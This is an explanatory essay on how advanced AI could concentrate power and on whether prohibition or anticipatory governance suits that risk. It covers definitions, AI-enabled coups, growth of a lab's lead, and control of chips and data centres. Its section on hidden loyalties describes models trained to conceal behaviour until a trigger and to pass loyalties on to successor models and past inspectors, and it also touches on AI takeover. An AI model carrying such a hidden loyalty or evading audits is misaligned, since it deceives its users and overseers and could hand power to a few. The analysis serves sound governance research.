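# Concentration of Power from Advanced AI: Prohibition or Anticipatory Governance

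## What concentrated power, prohibition and anticipatory governance mean

Concentration of power from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will give a few companies, governments or individuals far more control over everyone else than they have now. Exercising power has always required other people's cooperation. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and firms need staff, and any of these people can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. AI systems able to do such work would let a small group carry out large projects without first persuading anyone that the projects were a good idea.

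People who take the danger seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to prohibit the most powerful systems before anyone builds them. Others want governments to prepare to govern such systems by building up knowledge, staff and legal powers while the technology is still taking shape. A broad version of this approach is called anticipatory governance. Other proposals would impose limits only when a measured capability or risk passes a set threshold, or would spread AI widely enough that nobody gets far ahead.

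Power is already unequal. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But it also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even the strongest actors have to bargain with others. Some specialists are already worried about a change in this balance. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of the first-round panel in a mid-2024 survey of European AI experts were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, compared with 46% for disinformation. The panel had only 22 members, two of them from industry, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

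### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapt the definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Power in this sense comes in degrees and depends on results rather than office, so the only supplier of a chip that armies need may have far more power than a constitutional monarch. Power can be political, economic, military or epistemic. Epistemic power is control over facts and over what people know.

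Most concentrations of power, including some very harmful ones, fall short of what Stead and Hobbs call extreme. Their definition has three components, all of which must be present:

1. Acquisition: AI enables a single actor or a small group to gain the power.
2. Disempowerment: that actor uses the power to deprive most people of any real say.
3. Entrenchment: the resulting order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

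An actor can acquire power through better access to AI models or to the chips and data centres that run them. It can also do so by making better use of AI that everyone has, as when a government combines it with an existing security service. A lead may build up over years or open suddenly in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Disempowerment includes coups and mass surveillance, as well as the loss of wages and the manipulation of people's beliefs.

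Entrenchment is the component that distinguishes this danger from past tyrannies and monopolies. Rulers have depended on generals and senior officials who could turn on them. Ordinary people could withhold their labour or refuse to fight. Rival states applied pressure from outside, and every ruler eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these checks because loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition, automation could replace the workforce, a lead in AI could be self-reinforcing, and values built into AI systems could outlast the person who chose them. Lock-in is the usual term for the point after which nobody can realistically undo such an arrangement.

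A company that earns enormous profits because its AI model is the best on the market has acquired power through AI, but it does not meet the rest of the definition. Customers who pay too much still have a say over how they live, and the company's position is not entrenched as long as a competition authority can fine it or break it up. The company is an ordinary monopoly, and ordinary law is a reasonable way to deal with it. That judgement would change if the state came to depend so heavily on the company's models that no regulator could act against it without doing the state serious harm.

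An elected leader who replaces police officers with automated systems is a harder case. The leader gains power, because machines trained to obey them would carry out unlawful orders that officers could refuse. That power disempowers nobody until it is used, so the risk depends largely on whether the machines obey the leader or the law, and on whether courts and voters can still remove the leader. If the leader turned the police on the opposition and cancelled the next election, the result would be disempowerment, and probably entrenchment, within that country. That would still fall short of what Stead and Hobbs call an extreme risk, which is global disempowerment. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that seizing one institution may be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future.

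A laboratory whose newest model is six months ahead of its rivals' models may have the means of gaining power, but it has disempowered nobody, and its rivals will catch up unless the lead is self-reinforcing. People disagree most about whether it would be. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into a lasting one. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but grants that the explosion may not happen, or may fizzle and let the rivals catch up.

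The definition is more useful for classifying scenarios than for detecting one in progress. Entrenchment is about whether power will last, and the only sure way to confirm it is to try to undo an arrangement and fail. The definition also assumes that somebody gains the power, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which human influence declines as AI replaces human participation, without anyone seizing power.

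### AI that obeys and AI that escapes

In all three cases the AI does what its controllers want. AI takeover is a different danger, in which the systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have and humans, including the owners, lose control of them. An AI is misaligned if it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. 80,000 Hours points out that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans who control AI do so.

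However, the remedies can conflict. Putting all advanced development into one project would remove the competitive pressure to skimp on safety, which might make takeover less likely, but it would also give whoever runs the project an advantage over everyone else. Wide access to the best models narrows differences in power, but it gives more people dangerous capabilities, such as help with making bioweapons. 80,000 Hours notes that people tempted to seize power may hold back for fear that the AI will turn on them, and making AI reliably obedient would remove that fear. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for an official to do so.

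Some measures help with both dangers. An alignment audit, in which examiners look for hidden objectives in a model, can uncover a loyalty that an insider planted or a goal that the model picked up in training. Concentrating power would not necessarily improve safety. 80,000 Hours warns that a contest to become the sole controller could raise the stakes and push rivals to take greater risks.

### Deciding before the facts are in

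A government that waits for proof of any of this may act too late. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his wording in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young and people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so; by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

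Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is hard because, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, technologies grow to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. Ojanen and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, whose social risks are difficult to forecast until companies deploy it at scale. They add the "pacing problem", in which laws take years to enact and tend to fall behind the technology.

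Concentrated power makes the late side of the dilemma worse. Late control is usually slow and expensive, but it remains possible. Those who profited from the car, for example, could not abolish the legislature that later regulated exhaust fumes. Under extreme power concentration, the people who would have to correct the mistake have lost the ability to do so.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, and keeping several technical options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Croy objects that this advice still depends on prediction. Being able to correct course costs money, and a person who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it or which options will be worth having. The objection is a good one, but it has less force against an outcome that is, by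 definition, impossible to correct. Croy also accepts slow and correctable development where people can reliably predict the danger. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether anyone can yet do that for AI and political power.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for this situation. They share the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify inaction, but they differ considerably in what they require. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes the strictest version, under which nobody may do anything that might endanger public health or safety without first proving that it is not dangerous. Winter and Bullock reject this version because every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the rule would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and because it ignores the harm that regulation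 can do. They are more comfortable with the version the European Union endorses, in which officials weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models invokes that version.

Some scholars defend precaution only for catastrophic harms. They argue that if the possible loss is effectively infinite, as human extinction might be, even a small chance of it outweighs a likely but finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt that it settles anything about AI, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

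The strict version has a further difficulty when the harm is concentrated power. A developer might conceivably show by testing that a model will not help anyone make a poison. But laboratory tests cannot prove that no owner, minister or general will ever use the model to entrench himself, because that depends on politics, so for this harm the strict burden of proof amounts to a ban.

### From existing law to prohibition

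Suppose a company plans to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. If the government only enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards, the company goes ahead. Winter and Bullock associate this position with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer and the phrase "permissionless innovation".

A government that is preparing to regulate also lets the training proceed, but it makes the company report on what it is building, protects employees who disclose dangers, and pays for officials who can test the result. Winter and Bullock propose a strategy of this type, radical optionality, in which a government avoids heavy regulation now and spends freely on the capacity to regulate later.

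A use ban lets a company train a model but forbids anyone to use it for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists restrictions on such "red line" uses among the policy options that an OECD expert group prioritised. Use bans let people keep the benefits of a system, but they have a weakness as a defence against concentrated power, because the government that enforces the ban may be the user people should fear most.

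Licensing requires a company to get permission before it proceeds. In the strict form, which Winter and Bullock compare to American drug regulation, the regulator authorises only systems already proven safe. How far licensing differs from a ban depends on whether a careful firm can meet the conditions. If nobody knows how to meet them, licensing has the same effect as a ban.

Prohibition is a ban on developing a whole class of AI system, regardless of who develops it or why. It can be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

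In practice these types overlap. A legislature can prepare by passing a rule that takes effect only after a specified trigger, such as a dangerous test result, and the rule may then act as a prohibition. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules for their flexibility.

### Two meanings of anticipatory governance

The term "anticipatory governance" is confusing because writers use it for two different things. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, used it in his work on nanotechnology to mean a capacity. In his lecture slides *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), he derives "anticipate" from Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand, relates it to "capable" and "capacity", and says it is not a synonym for "predict". His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), describes a "broad-based capacity extended through society"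 for managing new technologies while that is still possible. The ingredients of this capacity are foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social with scientific research.

The OECD uses the term in much the same way. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) refers to "getting ahead" of technological developments and building governance capacities for the longer term. Perset and colleagues explain that foresight aims to widen the range of developments that policymakers consider, not to "get the future right".

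Winter and Bullock use the term differently. They describe supporters of anticipatory governance as optimists who think regulators can predict where a technology is going and write effective rules before anyone needs them. They argue that governments have been terrible at this, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. This is a fair objection to regulating on a confident forecast, but it does not apply to Guston or the OECD, who do not claim to know what will happen.

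Still, there are reasons for the confusion. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann also took anticipatory governance to mean preparedness based on knowledge of what may come. In a thesis on how people use anticipation in sustainability policy, Muiderman found that most practitioners combine several views of the future, including open-ended ones, but that the resulting policies are technocratic and oriented to prediction. An institution can therefore set out to build capacity and end up regulating on the basis of a forecast. Winter and Bullock admit that some anticipation is unavoidable, since their own plan rests on the prediction that transformative AI may arrive and will probably have both military and civilian uses. Much of that plan would count as anticipatory governance by Guston's definition, because it stresses expertise and flexible legal powers.

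Prohibition can also be anticipatory. A ban on superintelligence would take effect before any superintelligence existed, based on a forecast of what it would do, and this is the kind of early rule that Winter and Bullock criticise. It is less clear whether a ban would count as anticipatory governance under Guston's definition. Guston distinguishes anticipatory governance from both "do" and "ban", mentioning the moratoriums proposed by the campaigning organisations ETC Group and Friends of the Earth. But the same slides list licensing, restrictions and treaties among the available mechanisms. Guston seems to reject a choice between unrestrained development and a ban, while accepting restriction as one tool among many.

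Prohibition and anticipatory governance are therefore both forms of early action. A prohibition decides in advance that development may not go ahead, and anyone who wants to reverse that decision must make the case. Anticipatory governance, in the sense of capacity-building, leaves the decision open and builds the expertise and access to information needed to make it later. The two approaches differ less when a ban is conditional, because someone must then judge whether developers have met the conditions for lifting it, which requires much the same expertise and access.

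## How advanced AI could let a small group take power

Both a ban and a programme of preparation rest on a forecast that AI could let a small group take power. This has always been hard because other people must carry out the group's orders. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist politician, and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with a brigade of irregular troops, and the elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power, water and trains. Kapp's soldiers had obeyed him, but governing the country took far more people than occupying its capital, and he gave up after four days.

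Established dictators have the same problem in a milder form. They need police officers, censors and officials, any of whom may shirk, leak or conspire. The most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, because a general who can win wars is well placed to lead a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators have usually chosen loyal subordinates over able ones, and that their states are badly governed as a result. Gunitsky suggests that a ruler could use AI to end this trade-off, either by watching subordinates or by replacing them.

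China has tried using software to monitor its officials. A system named Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but in 2019 local governments began rolling it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Efforts to replace people with AI are at an earlier stage. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that such presenters need no salary and will never face arrest. They will also never protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she carried an anti-war sign onto a Russian news broadcast after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government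 operations within two years. These are statements of ambition, and the Chinese case is a reason to treat them with caution, because the officials threatened by the software were strong enough to resist it.

### A workforce loyal to one leader

The danger is clearest if AI succeeds in replacing people. In *AI-enabled coups*, a study for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, hacking and weapons design. They see an AI-enabled coup as similar to an AI takeover, except that the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. Three things would make an attempt easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in systems that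 other people rely on, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

Human soldiers can each decide whether to obey an order, but in an automated army, whoever sets the software's rules on whose orders come first controls how every unit behaves. A head of state could ask for personal priority on respectable grounds, because armed forces are supposed to obey their commander and having weapons question orders would slow them in battle. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but they think competition with rivals could lead to hurried adoption. The arrangement might do no visible harm for years, but it would allow the leader to carry out orders that human soldiers would have refused.

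In civilian government, loyal AI systems could monitor opponents, censor criticism and produce propaganda on a scale that would otherwise require a large secret police. After a coup, they could also replace workers who went on strike. Kapp could have used them in place of the clerks, bank staff and power-station operators who refused to work for him. He could even have done without Lüttwitz, because a ruler with a loyal AI workforce no longer needs the accomplices who helped him take power.

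A leader might gain much of this power legally. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president may direct and dismiss the officials who exercise it. In practice, one person cannot supervise some two million civilian employees, and officials keep a lot of discretion. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of the presidency and that AI eliminates them. For instance, an AI system could apply the president's preferences to every permit, audit and investigation, which no White House staff could do.

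"Eliminates" is probably too strong. AI would relieve the president's shortage of staff and attention, but courts could still issue injunctions and Congress could still refuse funding. AI might, however, change how those decisions take effect. A court order against the executive works because officials comply with it, sometimes against the president's wishes. If AI systems did the officials' work, the order would work only to the extent that the systems were instructed to respect it.

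Gunitsky doubts that a ruler can escape dependence on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check. They would influence which threats the ruler saw. During a revolt, they could let an alert arrive a few hours late, or let a recognition system fail, while they made a deal with the challenger. Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that governments already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began leaving the country after February 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes.

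This is a strong objection to the idea that one person could rule alone, but a weaker one to the idea that a small group could. Gunitsky compares the engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which by the second century was auctioning the empire. The Guard installed and removed emperors without giving ordinary Romans any more say. A regime that depended on thirty engineers would still be an extreme concentration of power, even if its nominal head feared them. The objection also depends on AI continuing to need human maintainers. Gunitsky expects that it will for the foreseeable future, whereas Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that could do such work itself.

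### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while favouring someone else's interests. A human spy does the same, but a spy is one person, while an organisation may run thousands of copies of a single model. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, who have the best access to models in development. If a company had already handed most of its research to AI, few human employees could notice anything wrong. AI systems that help to build their successors could also pass the loyalty on, until ministries and armies were using models that contained it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares a government using such models to one run by foreign double agents.

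There is limited evidence that a model could carry a hidden political loyalty. Davidson and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers deliberately built models that concealed a behaviour until a particular trigger appeared. These experiments show that concealment is possible, but to be useful to a conspirator, the loyalty would also have to last through repeated retraining and testing. The model would then have to detect the right moment and act competently in a situation nobody had rehearsed, since rehearsing on the real systems would risk exposure. Governments could reduce the danger further by buying from several developers, so that no single model ran everything.

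Whether inspectors can find hidden loyalties in a model depends largely on whether they are as good at the technical work as the people who built it. A company whose AI was far ahead of its inspectors' could probably hide such loyalties, so they are most worrying when a company has a large lead in capability.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A company or government agency could gain exclusive access to advanced AI by keeping its best model to itself. It may have good reasons to do so, since a model that can find security flaws in important software is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the few people with access would have something like a huge expert staff that nobody else could hire. They could use it to break into military networks, develop new weapons or find loopholes in a constitution. Such projects used to need many human specialists, any of whom might have alerted the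 authorities. Plotters who used AI instead would not face that risk.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why access to frontier models might narrow. Only a few organisations develop them, and rising costs could drive some of those out. A government could merge the remaining projects on security grounds. Inside a project, a chief executive or a minister could insist on personal control of the newest system. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of superintelligent AI systems. None of this is inevitable, because companies also have a strong reason to sell their best models: the revenue pays for the next ones. A company would keep its strongest system private only if it expected to gain more from using it than from selling it.

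### From control of AI to control of a country

A group with any of these advantages would still need armed force, or a way to make it unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to gain such force. A head of state could command automated forces directly, a company insider could exploit hidden loyalties in military systems, and a group with exceptional hacking ability could seize the army's own machines. A group might also develop its own weapons. It would not have to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in some past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

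Building a private arsenal is the least convincing of these routes, at least at first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to accelerate research enormously, but less so in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. New weapons need trials, factories and materials, all of which a government is likely to notice. The other routes use equipment that the state has already bought, so they depend on how far it has automated its forces. If an army's vehicles still need crews and mechanics, a plotter has much less to seize. Slow automation therefore delays the danger, and it favours people who already command an army over those who only have a better AI model.

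Davidson and colleagues suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI. Going from there to world rule is more speculative than a coup within one country. Other states would have had some warning and would still have their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons in several cases. The new ruler would need a lead large enough to overcome them all, or to make resistance seem pointless.

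Democratic backsliding is a slower path, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on the office one at a time. AI could identify officials who might resist, find legal grounds for removing them and take over their duties. It could also prepare prosecutions of opponents and write persuasive messages for millions of individual voters. Each step might look like ordinary hard politics, which would make backsliding harder to recognize than an attempted coup. An opposition could reverse any one step after winning an election, but the steps could add up until it cannot win.

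Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup study, thinks extreme concentration of power could come about without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that checks and balances "have evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" and may not work at AI speeds. Elections might continue while a small elite with vast AI workforces made the important decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different risk, in which humans lose influence even if no one seeks power.

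If technology advanced ten times as fast but people did not speed up, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, it would be as if everybody were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Courts and legislatures are slower than a crisis committee, and some government delays are compulsory. The American drug regulator, for example, must give at least fifteen days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. A leader who could act through AI in hours would have a considerable advantage over institutions that needed weeks to respond.

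The leader's opponents would have AI too. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Feldstein (2026) accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but finds that it also helps activists to organise and makes corruption far harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, despite its reputation for making repression cheaper and more precise. Both are good reasons to doubt that widely available AI favours rulers everywhere. They apply less to a ruler who has sole use of much stronger systems, because citizens would then be defending themselves with inferior tools. Whether anyone could get that far ahead therefore matters a great deal.

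### How a short lead could grow

No AI company is currently far ahead of the others. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. This could change if AI greatly increases the amount of research the world can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would grow much faster than it ever has. They think it likely that a century of technological progress would then take less than ten years.

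Cotra applies this to competition between companies. When AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same lead in calendar time becomes a larger lead in capability. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A company that was slightly ahead when its AI began to match human researchers might soon have systems far more powerful than anyone else's.

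Whether the gap grows in relative terms depends on the form of growth. Suppose the follower reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays constant. With capability doubling every six months, for example, the leader is always about 1.41 times as capable as the follower. But if the leader's capability at time *t*, in months, is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, then the follower's is 1/(*T* − *t* + 3). The ratio between them is (*T* − *t* + 3)/(*T* − *t*), which rises as *t* approaches *T*.

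| Months before *T* | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, growth as 1/(*T* − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.41 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 |

The follower is three months behind in every row and has not become slower or less competent. The two growth laws differ in how much a system's capability contributes to further progress. Under exponential growth, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. Under the second law, it improves four times as fast, so the leader benefits from each advance before the follower has it.

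The result depends entirely on the assumed growth law. If each discovery made the next one so much harder that progress continued at a constant speed, the ratio would shrink towards one and the follower would effectively catch up. If capability grew as the cube of 1/(*T* − *t*), the advantage one month before *T* would be 64 instead of 4. No real quantity reaches infinity, so any law of this type must fail before *T*, perhaps when the developer runs short of chips, electricity or experimental results. Nobody knows how close to *T* that would happen, or whether AI research will follow such a law at all.

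It is also hard to infer power from a ratio without knowing what an advantage of that size would let the leader do. One possible measure is effective compute, which counts improvements in method as if they were additional processing capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it has been growing more than thirtyfold a year, including improvements developers make after the main training run. At thirtyfold, a three-month lead gives a ratio of about 2.3, yet Cotra finds the leading companies' products interchangeable. A fourfold advantage might not be decisive either. For comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth in effective compute between OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-4 at nearly ten million-fold. Under the 1/(*T* − *t*) law, the leader would not reach even a hundredfold advantage until the last day before *T*, where the formula is least believable. An overwhelming lead would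 require steeper growth than that, or a follower who fell further behind.

The follower's delay may not stay fixed. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, study its products, steal its models or arrive at the same ideas independently. They also have a stronger reason to take risks if they think they are about to lose. These are the main reasons to expect rivals to stay close, and the recent record that Cotra describes gives them some support. But a company that did most of its research with AI could keep its methods secret more easily, since rivals would have fewer employees to hire away. It could also use its profits to buy chips that its rivals needed. The recent record comes from a period when the labs published a lot and sold most of what they built, so it is weaker evidence about a period when they might do neither.

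### Whether a leading company could overpower a state

A company with a large lead would still be subject to a government, but Cotra argues that the government might come to need the company more than the company needed it. People will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and police forces may need it to stop small armed drones. If one company's systems outclassed all others, only they would be good enough for these tasks. Cotra imagines the public having to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

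The armed forces would then depend on one supplier. If the supplier's AI put the company's instructions first, the company's chief executive would have more power over the state than any arms manufacturer has ever had. A company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Cotra thinks this is plausible if progress is fast enough, and proposes two rules to prevent it, one on selling access to internal models and one on training models to obey the law.

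A government can act before it becomes dependent, however. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an ordinary export-control order to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Gunitsky recounts that the company shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30. The company's employees, bank accounts and data centres were all within reach of the law, and would still be during the early part of any sudden acceleration. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, argues that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or partly, than to lose control of them.

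The June order shows that a government can stop a company when it chooses to, but a government might not recognise when it needs to act. It can easily see a model that a company sells, but not a much stronger one that the company uses only internally. Officials who relied on the company's systems for defence would also hesitate to switch them off. The government is therefore best able to stop a company early on, when it has the least reason to do so. Nationalisation would solve this problem, but it would give control of the strongest AI to a head of government who already commands an army.

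### Estimates of the overall risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought newsletter post whose author uses that pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely the various routes are. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the problem of misaligned AI. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions holding, the risk from this source would be about 11.5%. If superintelligence arrived without a solution to alignment, the more immediate danger would be AI takeover.

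A head of government is involved in most of the 23%. Routes that depend on the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could stop it. This ranking is consistent with the evidence on physical force and with the June order. It also suggests giving less weight to a scenario described by 80,000 Hours, in which a single company's executives come to dominate first the United States and then the world. That outcome is possible, but a private firm would have to build or capture powers that a head of government already has.

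One of the two main routes is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already control the courts and the security services but would still need better AI than anyone else's, which would be hard to get. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies cannot build frontier systems and will have to rent them from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' plans, and the US government has shown that it can withdraw access to American models. China is the exception, although private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build its frontier models, and the party would have to keep control of them. An autocracy that took the lead would still have to turn it into power over other countries, most of which would be trying to stop it.

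The other major route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The head of government lawfully commands the army and the police but has to contend with courts, voters and reluctant officials. The company has AI that could replace those officials, but it is vulnerable to prosecution and regulation. An alliance would remove the obstacle that makes company-led routes unlikely, because the government that ought to stop the company would be protecting it. Legislators, judges and rival companies could still oppose the alliance, and the partners might fall out, since each would have reason to fear the other once they had succeeded.

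The numbers deserve little weight. The author describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make guesses consistent with one another without making them accurate. Small differences in the inputs can also change the result a great deal. If a plot had to overcome four obstacles in turn, a 50% chance at each would give it a 6% chance of success overall, while a 70% chance at each would give it 24%. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because it rests on reasons that others can check, such as who commands an army and who can shut down a data centre.

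## Control of chips, data centres and models as infrastructure

Anyone who can shut down a data centre has power over the people whose work runs on it, even without plotting against anybody. A hospital group that books appointments, reads scans and pays staff through one company's AI has good reason to stay on friendly terms with that company. If ministries, banks and armies also depend on the company, it may get its way on many matters without making a threat.

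In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor could have a courtier executed on a whim but had little control over distant villages. A modern democratic government has less despotic power, but its infrastructural power lets it deduct tax from wages before workers receive them. Applied to companies, infrastructural power is the leverage they gain by controlling systems that others depend on for their ordinary activity. For example, a cloud company may be able to switch off software that the police need to make arrests.

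*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how such leverage works between countries. When most of a network's traffic passes through a few hubs, a government with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

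Both effects could occur with AI. A cloud company can suspend an account, and a company that hosts a model can often read what its customers type. Unlike SWIFT, it can also change the answers customers receive. An update might make a model slightly more reluctant to criticise a government, and few customers would notice.

These ideas extend the concept of monopoly, which is mainly about a supplier's power to raise prices and keep rivals out of a market. A company with a fifth of the market can have far more leverage over a customer who would need two years to leave than a monopolist has over buyers of something trivial. The owner of a hub may also want obedience or information more than money, so low prices do not prove that it lacks power.

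### Whether AI resembles a utility

People often compare AI to electricity, which matters for policy because governments commonly require electricity networks to serve everyone on equal terms at a regulated price. They do this because running a second set of cables down every street would be wasteful, but several competing models can run in the same data centre and serve customers anywhere. Two models may also give different advice on the same question, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. A regulator would struggle to define equal service from a product that varies in this way and changes every few months, which is harder than measuring voltage.

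The comparison with roads fails because owners of chips, data centres and models differ in how quickly they can cut people off. Closing a road stops the traffic at once. If a chip designer stops selling to a customer, the chips already delivered keep working, so the customer falls behind over months or years. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot cut off existing users.

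Payment systems are a closer match, since their operators can exclude users and monitor them. But a bank joins a payment network because other banks belong to it, and a hospital has no such reason to use the same model as a neighbouring hospital. The case for treating AI as a utility is therefore stronger for data centres and advanced chip factories, which are very expensive to duplicate, than for models.

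### Who controls each layer

AI depends on several layers of suppliers: companies that design chips, manufacture them, run them in data centres, train models on them and build applications on the models. Stead and Hobbs give three figures to show how concentrated control of the hardware is. They say that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The NVIDIA figure is reasonable, the TSMC figure is hard to confirm, and the compute figure is probably too high.

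The NVIDIA figure probably comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research group Epoch AI estimates sales from company reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips at the price customers pay but Google's own chips, called TPUs, at the price Google pays its suppliers, which makes Google's share by value smaller than it would be at market prices. Even if every rival chip were worth twice the recorded amount, however, NVIDIA would still have about 71% of the market.

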